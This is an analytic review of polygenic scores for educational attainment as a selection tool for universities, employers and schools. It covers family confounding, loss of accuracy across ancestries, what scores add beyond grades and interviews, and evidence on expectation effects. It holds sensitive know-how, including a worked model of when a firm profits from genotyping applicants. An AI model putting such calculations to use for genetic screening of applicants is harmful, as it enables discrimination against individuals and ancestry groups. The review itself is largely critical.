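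Researchers disagree about how much each cause contributes to the drop in prediction within families. Akimova and colleagues estimated the parents' indirect contribution in two ways. Controlling for the father's occupational status when the child was 11 lowered the coefficient by 21 percent. Among 3,414 adoptees, who mostly grew up with parents they were not related to, the coefficient was 22 to 27 percent lower than in the general population. A separate calculation suggested that assortative mating would lower the sibling estimate by a further 21 to 27 percent, and the two together roughly account for the whole drop. The researchers count the assortative mating part as direct, because people do carry those variants in their own DNA, and so conclude that 73 to 79 percent of the population effect is direct.

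That conclusion depends on stratification being small, and Tan and colleagues have evidence that it isn't. They ran a GWAS with parental controls in 17 cohorts and compared the results with ordinary GWAS slopes from the same people. For schooling, 48 percent of the variation in the ordinary slopes was unrelated to direct effects, even after adjustment for principal components. They think stratification is probably the main cause. A score built from ordinary slopes also lost much of its predictive power within families, while one built from direct effects lost little, which is the opposite of what assortative mating alone would have produced.

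Tan and colleagues' figure covers all the common variants in the genome, most of which have little or no effect on schooling. They expect the bias to be smaller among the strongest variants. The study of 1,095 families gives a reason to doubt this. When the parents' scores were included, a score made only from the strongest variants lost 60 percent of its association with achievement, while the full score lost 34 percent. But the sample was small, and the 60 percent loss includes parental effects and assortative mating as well as stratification.

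### What a selector is ranking

If schooling has a standard deviation of three years and the score explains 13 percent of the variance, two unrelated applicants whose scores differ by one standard deviation will differ by about 1.1 years of schooling on average. Two siblings with the same difference in scores will differ by about 0.6 years. The other half year comes from differences between families.

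The score itself also runs in families. With random mating, half of the variation in scores lies between families, and a child's expected score is the average of the parents' scores. If one applicant's parents are both one standard deviation above average and another's are both one below, the second applicant will have the higher score only about 2 percent of the time.

A selector could ask for a score built only from direct effects, which avoids family background. Tan and colleagues' version explained only 1.8 percent of the variance in their test of educational prediction, compared with 5.3 percent for a score built from ordinary slopes in the same data. Much of the gap may be noise, because family studies are smaller and use only half of the genetic variation, so larger family studies should improve the score.

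### Whether a predictor can ignore causes

The best-known defence of using the whole association is Plomin and von Stumm's *Polygenic scores* (2021). They argue that prediction and explanation are different goals, and that someone who wants to predict outcomes in a particular population should want the score to include the effects of assortative mating, family environment and even stratification, because all of them improve the prediction. Even in the chopsticks example, they consider any DNA difference that predicts the trait a legitimate source of prediction once the trait and the population are fixed. They also point out that parents rely on official ratings to choose English schools, although these ratings explain only 4 percent of the variance in exam results at 16, compared with 15 percent for a polygenic score.

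This is statistically correct. A forecast can be accurate without anyone knowing why, and correcting the score would make it less accurate in the population where researchers tested it. But Plomin and von Stumm are writing about research and early warning of problems, and their argument has several weaknesses when applied to selection.

The argument holds for one fixed population, and Plomin and von Stumm treat prediction in other populations as a separate issue. A selector has to consider both, because next year's applicants are not the people in the GWAS. *Variable prediction accuracy of polygenic scores within an ancestry group* compared scores whose weights came from siblings with scores whose weights came from unrelated people, using the same variants and equally precise estimates. The two did about equally well for blood pressure and hair color, but the weights from unrelated people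 predicted schooling and household income much better. The researchers warn that this gain comes from social patterns that differ between places and classes, so it may not carry over even to people of the same ancestry. In a Chinese biobank, Tan and colleagues found that the direct effects on schooling accounted for more variance than the ordinary slopes did, the reverse of the European result. How the biobank recruited its members may explain some of this.

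An employer or university that uses the score may also change the conditions that made it predictive. If past students with high scores stayed in education partly because their parents could pay, a university that offers full scholarships removes one reason the score predicted who stayed.

In *Can education be personalised using pupils' genetic data?*, the education score correlated 0.37 with exam results at 16, and parents' years of education and social position predicted the results about as well. A selector who doesn't care why a score predicts results should be just as willing to rank applicants by their parents' degrees, which would be cheaper. Most selectors would refuse, because they think applicants should succeed on their own abilities. The same objection applies to the part of the score that reflects the parents' circumstances.

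### Accuracy in other ancestries

Polygenic scores for education transfer less well across ancestries than scores for most traits. Among people of African ancestry in the two American samples, Okbay and colleagues' score explained 1.3 and 2.3 percent of the variance in schooling. That is 11 and 15 percent of its accuracy among people of European ancestry in the same samples.

*Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes* (Alemu, Young and colleagues, 2025) measured the loss of accuracy for dozens of traits in UK Biobank by dividing the R² in each ancestry group by the R² among Europeans. In every other group, scores for cognition and education had the lowest ratios of any category. The second column below gives the average ratios for that category. The last two columns apply them to a score that explains 12 percent of the variance in schooling among Europeans,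 using the earlier formula for guessing whether someone is in the top or bottom half of the outcome.

| Ancestry | Accuracy relative to Europeans | Variance explained | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| European | 100% | 12% | 61% |
| South Asian | 43% | 5.2% | 57% |
| East Asian | 15% | 1.8% | 54% |
| African | 12% | 1.4% | 54% |

Part of the loss comes from genetic differences between populations. The nearby variants that stand in for a causal one in a GWAS may be inherited with it in Europeans but not elsewhere. A variant that is common in Europe may also be rare in West Africa, where it can explain few differences between people, while variants that are common only in West Africa never got a proper weight. Alemu and colleagues calculated that if these were the only problems, scores should keep 36 percent of their accuracy in people of African ancestry, 79 percent in East Asians and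 87 percent in South Asians, averaged over all traits.

The two genetic causes explain most of the loss for people of African ancestry but only a quarter to a third of it for the Asian groups. The rest probably comes from differences in environment, in how strongly genes affect the trait, or in the family and social patterns described above. Scores built from family-based weights might avoid the effects of those family and social patterns, but in this study they clearly helped only for body mass index in people of African ancestry. Most were too weak to predict anything measurable in the African and East Asian groups.

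Larger and more diverse GWASs would help. Abdellaoui and colleagues report that the first large GWAS of schooling in East Asia, on people in South Korea and Taiwan, found a genetic correlation of 0.87 with the European results, so the variants seem to have broadly similar effects in both populations. Yet a score that combined the two sets of results explained at most 4.0 percent of the variance in schooling in East Asian samples, according to *Shared genetic architectures of educational attainment in East Asian and European populations*.

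### Differences within one ancestry group

Choosing only applicants of European ancestry would not make the accuracy uniform. *Variable prediction accuracy of polygenic scores within an ancestry group* used 337,536 unrelated people whom UK Biobank classified as "White British". The researchers held back some members of each subgroup, ran the GWAS on others and compared how well the scores predicted:

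- A blood pressure score was 1.15 times as accurate for women as for men.
- A body mass index score was 1.4 times as accurate for the youngest quarter as for the oldest.
- A schooling score was twice as accurate for people in the most deprived quarter as for those in the least deprived.

The last gap is as large as some gaps between continents. It also seems to contradict the British cohort results, in which a higher score brought almost no extra schooling to people whose parents were in the lowest class. The cohort study measured class by parents' occupation, which comes before schooling, while UK Biobank recorded how deprived people were as adults, which is partly a result of schooling. Grouping people by something their education helped to cause can distort R² in each group. So the size of the class difference is uncertain, and a selector can't tell in advance whether the score will work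 better for poorer or richer applicants.

Newer work suggests that ancestry poorly predicts how wrong a score will be for one person. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Three open questions in polygenic score portability*, predicted 15 physical traits in 69,500 people and measured each person's genetic distance from the GWAS sample. For height, distance explained 0.5 percent of the variation in the size of the errors. For most traits, a measure of neighborhood deprivation explained more than distance did, but still no more than about half a percent. Such low figures are expected because individual errors are mostly noise. The study did not include schooling, where social conditions probably matter more.

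### Average scores and a single cut-off

Differences between groups' average scores are a separate problem from low accuracy within a group. The difference between the average scores of groups A and B is the sum over all variants of 2 × weight × (frequency in A − frequency in B), so very small errors in the weights can add up. Suppose a million variants each differ in frequency by one percentage point, and each weight is wrong by a thousandth of a week of schooling in the direction that favors A. Group A's average is then too high by 2 × 0.01 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 20 weeks, from errors too small to detect in any single variant.

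Duncan, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of polygenic risk score usage and performance in diverse human populations*, calculated polygenic scores for height for 2,577 people from around the world. Changing routine settings, such as the p-value cut-off or the population used to identify correlated variants, moved the populations' score distributions closer together or further apart. Populations with higher average scores were also taller when the weights came from one large GWAS, but this relationship disappeared when the weights came from UK Biobank.

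Polygenic scores can also be systematically biased when used to compare populations. *Population differentiation of polygenic score predictions under stabilizing selection* shows that when evolution favors a similar middle value of a trait everywhere, scores made from variants discovered in one population exaggerate the differences between populations, because undiscovered variants tend to offset those differences. Differences in variant frequencies do not by themselves imply a difference in the average genetic value of a trait. Kleman, Lin and colleagues (2026) made the same point with simulations in *Tread lightly interpreting group differences in genetic risk* and concluded that current scores cannot reliably distinguish true differences from artifacts.

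When admission depends on a single cut-off, these artifacts can change who gets in. For example, with 800 applicants of European ancestry and 200 of African ancestry, a cut-off might admit the top tenth of the European group, or 80 people. It would also admit 20 of the 200 if both groups had the same distribution of scores. An artifact that lowered the second group's average by half a standard deviation would reduce that number to 7 or 8, while one that raised the average by the same amount would increase it to 43. The applicants are the same in all three cases, so the differences come only from how the analyst built the score.

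Selectors could compare applicants only with others of similar ancestry, as medical researchers do by adjusting scores for principal components, but Kleman and colleagues show that this adjustment assumes populations do not differ on average. When they applied it to a score for skin pigmentation, which does differ between populations, all the differences vanished. The adjustment also requires selectors to classify applicants by ancestry, which raises questions under race discrimination law, and many people fit no category. Alemu and colleagues left out the Latin American group because its mixed ancestry was too complex to analyze.

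Even a perfect adjustment would only equalize the admission rates. At the accuracies in the table above, if a selector admitted the top-scoring tenth of each group, the European-ancestry applicants admitted would average 0.61 standard deviations more schooling than their group as a whole, compared with 0.21 for the African-ancestry applicants. Selection would therefore be much closer to random among African-ancestry applicants.

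## What a score adds to grades, tests, essays and interviews

Selectors usually already have grades, tests, essays or interviews, so a polygenic score matters for what it adds to them. Even among applicants of European ancestry, for whom scores work best, a score adds almost nothing once a school has earlier exam results. Nobody has measured what it adds to predictions of job performance. A firm might still buy the score, because a cheap predictor can pay for itself without being a good one.

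### Picking the top tenth

Suppose a university knows nothing about its applicants except an education score that correlates 0.35 with the outcome it cares about, an R² of about 12 percent. It admits the tenth with the highest scores. If the score and the outcome both follow bell curves, the result takes three steps to work out:

1. The top tenth of a bell curve starts 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, and the people in it average 1.755.
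2. Their average outcome is the correlation times that figure: 0.35 × 1.755 = 0.61 standard deviations above the mean.
3. Their outcomes still vary widely around that average, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.35²) = 0.94. The overall median is therefore 0.61/0.94 = 0.66 of these narrower standard deviations below a typical admitted student, which puts about 74 percent of them above it. The line for the true top tenth is (1.28 − 0.61)/0.94 = 0.71 above, and about 24 percent of them clear it.

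The same steps work for any predictor.

| Basis for choosing the top tenth | Correlation with outcome | Average outcome (standard deviations) | Above the median | In the true top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 0 | 0 | 50% | 10% |
| Polygenic score | 0.35 | 0.61 | 74% | 24% |
| Stronger predictor | 0.60 | 1.05 | 90% | 39% |

The score finds more than twice as many top performers as a lottery would, but three out of four people it picks are not top performers. A vendor and a critic could therefore describe it very differently, and both would be telling the truth.

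Data from real pupils match the calculation well. *Can education be personalised using pupils’ genetic data?* covers 3,453 pupils from the Bristol area. Of the tenth with the highest education scores, 24 percent were also in the top tenth in their exams at 16. The score correlated 0.37 with the exam results, and the bell-curve method gives 25 percent for that correlation. Choosing pupils by what the school knew about them at 11 raised the share to 51 percent, which the method gives for a correlation of about 0.75.

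### Why the gain shrinks

A selector who already has grades needs the incremental R², which depends on how much the score and the grades overlap. With one existing predictor, the formula is:

incremental R² = (r_s − r_g × r_sg)² / (1 − r_sg²)

Here r_s is the correlation between the score and the outcome, r_g the correlation between grades and the outcome, and r_sg the correlation between the score and grades. Keep the score at 0.35 and the grades at 0.60, so that grades alone explain 36 percent of the variance, and change only the overlap:

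| Correlation between score and grades | Incremental R² | Variance explained by both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.3 points | 48.3% |
| 0.15 | 6.9 points | 42.9% |
| 0.30 | 3.2 points | 39.2% |
| 0.45 | 0.8 points | 36.8% |

With an overlap of 0.30, adding the score raises the share of admitted students who are in the true top tenth from 39 to 41 percent. The university has to genotype a thousand applicants to gain these two students per hundred places.

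Polygenic scores and school marks are bound to overlap to some extent. If a child inherits variants that make reading easier, the effect will have shown up in their marks for years before anyone uses those marks for selection. The marks also reflect illness, teaching, effort and everything else that happened to the child, which DNA can't.

### Pupils with a school record

The Bristol study is the most direct evidence because the researchers linked each pupil's genotype to national exam records. At 16, the polygenic score for education explained 12.9 percent of the variance in exam results beyond age and sex, compared with 19 percent for parents' years of education and 21.4 percent for their social position. Results from age 14, together with age and sex, explained 65.1 percent, and adding the polygenic score to earlier results produced hardly any visible gain.

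An R² of 65.1 percent corresponds to a correlation of 0.81. If the score correlated 0.37 with the results at both 14 and 16, the formula would give an incremental R² of about 0.6 of a percentage point.

The researchers also measured how well each predictor separated the future top tenth of pupils from the rest (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). Earlier results reached 0.83 to 0.95, depending on pupils' age when they took the tests, while the genetic scores reached 0.61 to 0.70. After the researchers removed what earlier results and basic pupil records could predict, the genetic scores reached only 0.51 to 0.56.

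The score is most likely to help before a pupil has any grades. For results at age 7, it added 4.8 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.1 to 7.3) to what a school knows from a pupil's age, sex, eligibility for free meals, special needs and first language. A later review, *Implications of the genomic revolution for education research and policy*, cites the study as evidence that genetic data add very little to facts such as age, sex and free school meals. That is a little too strong for seven-year-olds, for whom the gain was modest but real. The gain disappears once a school has the pupil's own earlier results. At age 7, a school could also ask about the parents' education and social position, each of which identified the top tenth of pupils slightly better than the score did (0.70 against 0.68).

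A supporter of scores could fairly object that the study used a weaker score than those available today. Its weights came from the 2018 GWAS without the 23andMe customers, which left about 763,000 people. But a stronger score also correlates more closely with earlier grades, which limits how much more it adds. If the variance the score explained rose by a third, the 0.6 points in the example above would become about 0.8 under the formula. The case for scores at school entry would improve by more, since there are no earlier grades for them to overlap with.

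### Essays and teachers' ratings

Selectors also use softer evidence, such as essays and teachers' ratings. Wolfram compared polygenic scores with essays and teachers' ratings from age 11 in the same members of the 1958 British cohort. The table gives held-out R² for a model built on each source alone and, for the two main outcomes, a stacked model that used all three. The rows for those two outcomes cover 3,399 people.

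| Outcome | Teachers' ratings | Essay | 33 polygenic scores | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General cognitive ability at 11 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Highest education by 33 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Reading at 11 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.14 | |
| Mathematics at 16 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.17 | |
| Non-verbal ability at 11 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.11 | |
| Motivation at school | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.05 | |

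One short essay told the model nearly four times as much about a child's ability as 33 polygenic scores did. Almost all of that came from the embedding, since adding more than 500 other measures of vocabulary, sentiment, readability and spelling barely improved on it. Length alone did far worse, often by a factor of five to ten. (An essay can also carry some genetic information of its own, which matters for auditing a model.)

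The polygenic scores did better at predicting schooling. They came within 0.07 of the essay and did as well as a model built from seven facts about the family, including the parents' education and social class, which reached 0.18 or 0.19. Parents' education alone reached only 0.12. This result is more favorable to genetics than the Bristol study's, possibly because Wolfram used 33 scores at once, some of them for traits like household income, and did not correct for population stratification. Another possible reason is that the outcome was final education, which depends more on family circumstances than exam results do. Anyone relying on the 0.19 should check that members of the 1958 cohort were not in the GWASs that supplied the weights.

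A selector needs to know the incremental R² of the scores over essays and teachers' ratings, but the article's text is inconsistent on this. It puts the scores' unique contribution to schooling at 0.23, which can't be right because teachers' ratings alone reach 0.29 and all three sources together reach 0.38, leaving at most about 0.09 for the scores. According to the article, adding essays to teachers' ratings also raises R² by 0.07. If so, those two together reach 0.36 and the scores add about 0.02.

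Wolfram calls the polygenic scores' contribution to predicting cognitive ability minimal. Combining teachers' assessments with essays brought a gain of 0.11. This must be a gain over the essays' 0.57, because adding it to the teachers' 0.62 would exceed the full model's result. Teachers and essays together therefore reach 0.68, which again leaves about 0.02 for the scores.

An increase from 0.36 to 0.38 would raise the share of selected people who are truly in the top tenth for schooling from 39 to 40 percent. On the most generous reading, an increase from 0.29 to 0.38 would raise that share from 35 to 40 percent.

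Wolfram built the scores by clumping and thresholding with one fixed cut-off, and expects newer methods to predict better without changing the overall pattern of results. Ready-made scores from the Polygenic Index Repository did worse than his for every outcome but one. Futurism reports that Wolfram and the geneticist Alex Strudwick Young launched Herasight, a genetics startup in the IVF business, which gives him a commercial interest in genetic prediction. Any bias from that interest would probably have favored the scores, but they ranked last on every outcome.

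The study leaves out one advantage of DNA, which is that coaching can't change it. These children wrote with nothing at stake, and their teachers rated them for researchers. An applicant today can hire a coach or have a language model write the essay, and a teacher who knows that a rating decides admission may be generous. Essays and ratings would therefore probably lose some accuracy in real selection, while polygenic scores would lose none for that reason. The size of the loss is uncertain, but it would have to be large to make essays and ratings as inaccurate as polygenic scores.

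### Interviews and ability tests

The ordinary methods employers use to predict job performance are weaker than psychologists used to think. A method's validity is the correlation between its results and later job performance. For more than two decades, the standard reference was a 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter, which put the validity of ability tests at 0.51. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that validities are considerably lower. Their follow-up for practitioners, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), lists the old and new estimates side by side.

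| Selection method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same questions for everybody) | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| General ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Most of the change comes from how researchers correct for restriction of range, the narrowing of test results that occurs when firms hire only some applicants. Researchers used to estimate this narrowing from studies that tested applicants and then followed the people hired, and they applied the same large correction to every study. But about 80 percent of the studies tested current employees, whom firms had almost never hired on the test in question, so there was usually little narrowing to correct for.

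Even the revised figure for ability tests may be too high for modern jobs. The old studies were at least 50 years old and mostly from manufacturing, and a newer analysis by Griebe and colleagues of 113 studies from this century puts the figure at 0.23. Validity also varies widely around the averages. Structured interviews have the highest average, but the middle 80 percent of their validities runs from 0.18 to 0.66, so a badly designed one may be little better than an informal conversation.

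Not everybody accepts the revision. Oh, Le and Roth argued that range restriction can also matter in studies of current employees. Sackett and colleagues agree that it can, but only if the firm hired a tenth of applicants or fewer using a selection method that correlated above 0.70 with the test, which they think is implausible as an average. Other critics object that the revision involves too many judgment calls and that it is too early to demote ability tests.

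The validity of a polygenic score in hiring can only be estimated roughly. Wolfram's 33 scores explained 15 percent of the variance in childhood ability, a correlation of 0.39. If they predicted job performance only through ability, their validity would be 0.39 × 0.31 = 0.12 with the older estimate for ability tests, or 0.09 with the newer one. The top tenth of applicants chosen with a validity of 0.12 would average 0.21 standard deviations above the mean in performance, and 14 percent of them would be in the true top tenth. With a structured interview, the figures are 0.74 standard deviations and 28 percent.

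If the critics are right and the older estimate of 0.51 for the ability test's validity holds, the score's validity by this route rises to 0.20. But the ability test would then also predict much better, and it measures ability directly, while the score only estimates it.

Employers can also combine selection methods. Sackett and colleagues estimate a validity of 0.61 for a combination of six common ones, including ability tests, structured interviews, biographical questionnaires and integrity tests. Leaving out the ability test lowers the validity only to 0.56 and narrows the gap between Black and White applicants' results. An employer using such a combination has little use for a weak proxy for ability, such as a polygenic score.

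### Why a firm might buy a weak score anyway

Meyer, Papageorge and colleagues (2024) argue in *Potential corporate uses of polygenic indexes* that low accuracy won't necessarily keep companies from using polygenic scores. They model a profit-maximizing firm that can learn something about one consumer's genome, and show that in some economic conditions the firm would pay for a noisy score that reduces its uncertainty only a little. Their two scenarios involve insurance and financial services, not hiring.

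The same economic reasoning is easy to work through for an employer. Information is worth money when it changes a decision. Say that the evidence on file gives an applicant an expected value to the firm of m dollars, after wages, compared with leaving the post empty. A new measurement would move that estimate up or down by a typical amount s, which is the standard deviation of workers' value multiplied by the square root of the incremental R². The firm hires if the final estimate is above zero. On average, the measurement is then worth

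value = s × φ(m/s) − |m| × Φ(−|m|/s)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the share of the curve below it.

In an invented case, one standard deviation of performance is worth $20,000 a year, and the score has its full validity of 0.12 because it does not overlap with the other measures. Then s is $2,400. For a borderline applicant, with m at zero, the score is worth about $960, and genotyping costs about $30. For an applicant the firm already expects to be worth $5,000, the score is worth only about $16, because it would almost never change the decision.

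So the firm would pay for the borderline applicant and skip the other. It would also often be wrong. With a correlation of 0.12, the score places a person in the correct half of performers about 54 percent of the time. The firm still profits on average over many decisions, but each rejected applicant gets only one. The usual reassurance that polygenic scores can't predict an individual's outcome therefore gives a firm no reason to avoid using them.

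The model is less favorable when an employer tests everybody. Suppose it interviews every applicant, with a validity of 0.42, and hires one in ten. If the score and the interview don't overlap, adding the score raises validity from 0.42 to 0.437. The gain per hire is 0.017 × 1.755 × $20,000, or about $590 in the first year, and genotyping ten applicants costs $300. If overlap with the interview cut the incremental R² from 1.4 to 0.2 percentage points, the gain would be about $80 and the employer would lose money in that year. It might recover the cost if the workers it hires stay for several years.

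For hiring, then, the argument depends on a few conditions:

- **The score must predict performance in that job, beyond what is on file.** The figure of 0.12 is a guess. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation that size at the usual 5 percent significance level, an employer would need genotypes and performance records for about 550 people. For a correlation of 0.045, which is what an incremental R² of 0.2 points amounts to, it would need about 3,900.
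- **Many decisions must be close.** An insurer can adjust the price for every customer by a few dollars, so a slight change in the estimate is always useful to it. An employer mostly makes yes-or-no decisions, and for clear cases a slight change does nothing.
- **The full cost must stay near the laboratory's price.** Applicants may refuse to give saliva and go to a competitor, and an unlawful test could cost far more than it earns.
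- **No better use of the money can be available.** An employer with unstructured interviews would gain much more by asking everybody the same questions. Going from 0.19 to 0.42 is worth about $8,000 per hire in the first year on the same assumptions.

The last condition is the hardest to meet today, since few employers have run out of cheaper improvements. It is easiest to meet when a firm has no other information, such as when it screens very young applicants with no work history, or when someone else has already paid for the genotyping. A DNA file that an applicant uploads costs the employer almost nothing, so even the $16 in the example above is worth having.

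## Proposals to use scores in schools and the evidence on them

A polygenic score adds the most information when a school has no earlier results for a pupil. The best-known proposals would use scores to help decide what teaching or support a child gets. Few researchers defend using them to decide which pupils to admit.

### What researchers have proposed

The psychologist Kathryn Asbury and the behavioral geneticist Robert Plomin made the best-known case for using genetic prediction in schools in their 2013 book *G is for Genes*. They argued that some children find reading, arithmetic and technology hard because of their genes, and that schools should give these children as much individual support as they need. They expected schools to be able to use DNA chips to predict each pupil's strengths and weaknesses and plan teaching around them (Matthews, Lebowitz and colleagues, *Pygmalion in the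 genes?*, 2021). Plomin later called this "precision education".

A narrower proposal is to use scores to find children likely to have dyslexia, ADHD or autism before they fall behind. In 2021 the Early Intervention Foundation, a British research centre, put this idea to a series of expert workshops. Asbury, McBride and Bawn (2022) report in *Can genomic research make a useful contribution to social policy?* that most participants thought scores could one day identify such children, and preferred monitoring them to intervening automatically. Participants were more doubtful about giving schools extra money for pupils with low polygenic scores for education, as English schools get for poorer pupils. Opinion was divided, but overall they felt that the risks outweighed the benefits.

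Others hope to find able pupils held back by poor circumstances. Callier and Prince (2024), in *The Legal Uncertainties of Sociogenomic Polygenic Scores*, suggest that researchers might look for people with high education scores and poor results, then ask what they have in common, such as social class. The method compares groups, so it can't establish that any one pupil is being held back. Its results are also hard to interpret. In the British cohorts described earlier, people from the lowest occupational class who had higher scores got almost no more schooling than those with lower scores. Poverty may have kept able people from going further, or the score may work badly in those families.

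Some policies draw on genetic research without testing anyone's DNA. Asbury and colleagues cite a proposal by Byrne and others that money for struggling readers should go to the individual child instead of the school. Byrne's group reasoned that differences in reading come mainly from genes and from experiences that siblings don't share. The proposal would only require a teacher to notice that a child was struggling.

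None of these proposals involves choosing pupils by score. Callier and Prince describe a high school that collects applicants' scores for education and risk-taking, but only as a possible future. Straub, Harerimana and colleagues, in *Towards unified best practices in behavioural and social science genetics*, know of no well-documented case of discrimination by polygenic score, although they list selection by academic institutions among the plausible risks. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Navigating genomics and education* (2025) compares the idea with England's grammar schools, which choose pupils by a test at age 11. That test predicts later achievement far better than a polygenic score does, yet selecting pupils by it is still highly controversial. Support based on scores can easily become selection, though. For example, a school that gives low scorers an easier course is streaming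 pupils by score, even if it calls the policy something else.

### Scores and mathematics classes in American high schools

*Genetic associations with mathematics tracking and persistence in secondary school* (Harden, Domingue and colleagues, 2020) compared students' polygenic scores for education with their official high school transcripts. The sample was 3,635 unrelated students of European ancestry from Add Health, who were in American high schools in the mid-1990s. The scores were based on the 2018 GWAS, and no teacher or student saw them.

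American high schools teach mathematics as a sequence of courses, and students' first course strongly predicts how far they get. In ninth grade, at about age 14, 51 percent of the students took Algebra 1, 29 percent took an easier course, and 20 percent took geometry or a more advanced course. Of those who started in geometry or above, 44 percent completed calculus, compared with 4.2 percent of those who started in Algebra 1.

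Students with polygenic scores one standard deviation higher had about 1.8 times the odds of starting in a more advanced course. Controlling for the family's and school's social position reduced this ratio to about 1.6, and the pattern held among students at the same school. Students with higher scores also took more advanced courses in later years.

Even among students with the same mathematics grades and similar social backgrounds, a polygenic score one standard deviation higher was associated with 26 percent higher odds of taking mathematics in tenth grade, 15 percent in eleventh and 13 percent in twelfth. These differences are small. If a student had a 55 percent chance of continuing, 13 percent higher odds would raise it to 58 percent. Course grades are also a cruder measure of achievement than the national exam results in the Bristol study, where the score added almost nothing to the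 exam results.

The researchers then compared schools, measuring advantage by the share of students whose mothers had finished high school. At a less advantaged school, a student with an average score moved up 1.6 steps in the mathematics sequence after ninth grade. At a more advantaged school, only students in about the bottom 7 percent of scores moved up so little. High scorers continued in mathematics for about as long in both kinds of school, so the advantaged schools mostly helped students with average and low scores. The chance of taking calculus depended on both the score and the school.

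| Student's education score | Less advantaged school | More advantaged school |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 6% | 11% |
| Two standard deviations above average (top 2%) | 24% | 31% |

Harden and colleagues see a serious loss of talent here, since about seven in ten of the top scorers never took calculus even at the advantaged schools. The evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion, because the score predicts years of schooling, and only weakly, so many of the top scorers may not have been especially good at mathematics. The comparison between schools is more convincing because it compares students with the same score. But those students can still differ in ways the score doesn't measure, including how much their parents help, and the study can't show which features of the schools made the difference.

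When the researchers compared siblings, the one with the higher score did not persist longer in mathematics. The number of sibling pairs was small, so this doesn't rule out a direct genetic effect, but it is unclear how much of the pattern comes from differences between families. The study was also small for detecting interactions between scores and environments. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics cites an estimate that researchers need at least 4,000 people to detect a medium-sized interaction and 75,000 to detect a smaller one. Several studies of family environments found no interaction, but a large Norwegian study of schools found that low scores mattered less at high-performing schools, consistent with the American result.

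### Finding the right children

Critics first object that scores are too inaccurate to guide decisions about one child. Benjamin and colleagues, whose group produced the 2022 education score, say that using it for decisions in education would be extremely premature. Supporters can reply that a rough score is enough for early identification, because a flagged child would only be assessed more closely.

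The better of the two dyslexia scores described earlier would be a rough guide for schools, since its correlation with reading is about 0.20. If a school flagged the tenth of children with the worst scores, about 17 percent of them would be among the weakest tenth of readers, compared with 10 percent if it picked children at random. The school would miss about 83 percent of the weakest readers. Education scores do better, but Benjamin and colleagues estimate that common variants will never predict more than about 20 percent of the variance in schooling. Even with a score that good, only about 29 percent of the flagged children would be in the lowest tenth for schooling.

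A school would therefore overlook most of the children who need help if it monitored only those flagged, and it wouldn't need the scores if it monitored everybody. *Ethics, genomics and education* (2025), the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' summary of a workshop with 19 experts, notes that scores for dyslexia and ADHD are worse than existing non-genetic measures at identifying children at risk.

Accuracy is a bigger problem when pupils differ in ancestry. *Wrestling with Social and Behavioral Genomics* (Meyer, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2023), a consensus report from the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, calls for a compelling justification before anybody conducts, funds or publishes a study that compares racial, ethnic or ancestry groups on a sensitive trait. All the authors agree that the design must at least be able to give scientifically valid results, and some would also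 require the likely benefits to society to outweigh the risks. The report is about research, not school policy, but a school that ranked a mixed intake by education score would be making this kind of comparison. It would fail the first condition, because current scores can't reliably separate true differences between groups from artifacts.

### What a low score does to expectations

A score could also harm children by changing what they and others expect of them. Matthews and colleagues tested this in 2021 with 477 American adults aged 18 to 25, whom they recruited online and randomly assigned to three groups. One group imagined having received a low education score, another imagined having received a high one, and a control group read nothing about scores. Everyone then answered questions about themselves.

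The table gives the gap between the low-score group and the control group in standard deviations. The last column shows where the average member of the low-score group would rank in the control group if answers followed a bell curve.

| Measure | Gap | Percentile in control group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in one's ability to do well in school | 0.62 | 27th |
| Sense of competence | 0.59 | 28th |
| Self-esteem | 0.35 | 36th |
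| View of one's educational potential | 0.34 | 37th |

In this experiment, imagining a low score did harm, but imagining a high score produced no significant change. Imagining a low score did not change participants' beliefs about whether people in general can become more intelligent through effort. In a second experiment, 439 other young adults rated an imaginary classmate. Those who read that she had a low score thought she had less educational potential and was less able to do well in school.

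These are fairly large effects for one paragraph of text, but the experiment probably exaggerates them. The researchers asked people to answer as though they had a low score, which comes close to telling them what to say. Participants read that high scorers were likely to complete more years of school, but not how weak the prediction was. They were all adults, none had received a real result, and the study did not measure schoolwork.

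Matthews, Zhang and Martschenko (2024), in *Schoolhouse risk*, found the effect again in two larger experiments with 1,188 students each. Students who imagined a low score rated themselves lower than the control group did on four measures in the first experiment and two in the second. Some of them also read information meant to soften the news. It seemed to help their sense of competence in the first experiment but not in the second, and the researchers concluded that their samples were too small to show whether it works. Schools therefore can't count on such information to prevent the harm.

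Health research offers some evidence on how people respond to real genetic test results. Matthews and colleagues (2021) describe a study in which older adults who were told they carried a variant linked to Alzheimer's disease did worse on memory tasks than carriers who were not told. In another study, people who received an unfavorable genetic result for exercise capacity did worse on a fitness test than people who received a favorable one.

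Teachers' expectations may matter as much as pupils' own. England once judged schools with a model that adjusted for pupils' backgrounds, including eligibility for free school meals. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, England dropped it over concerns that it built in lower expectations for eligible pupils. Like a polygenic score, eligibility predicts achievement on average but predicts little about an individual child. Pupils can move out of poverty or improve their marks, but a polygenic score would stay with them through school and beyond.

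### Who would get the help

In an essay on social and behavioral genomics, the American bioethicists Daphne Martschenko, Lucas Matthews and Maya Sabatello warn that precision education could favor children who already have advantages, because it needs scarce resources, including trained staff as well as tests. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics sees a similar risk in England, where families often have to make a formal case to get support for special needs. If officials accepted polygenic scores as evidence, parents with more money and knowledge would be better placed to use them. The Council suggests that these parents may already have the same advantage with diagnoses of ADHD and dyslexia.

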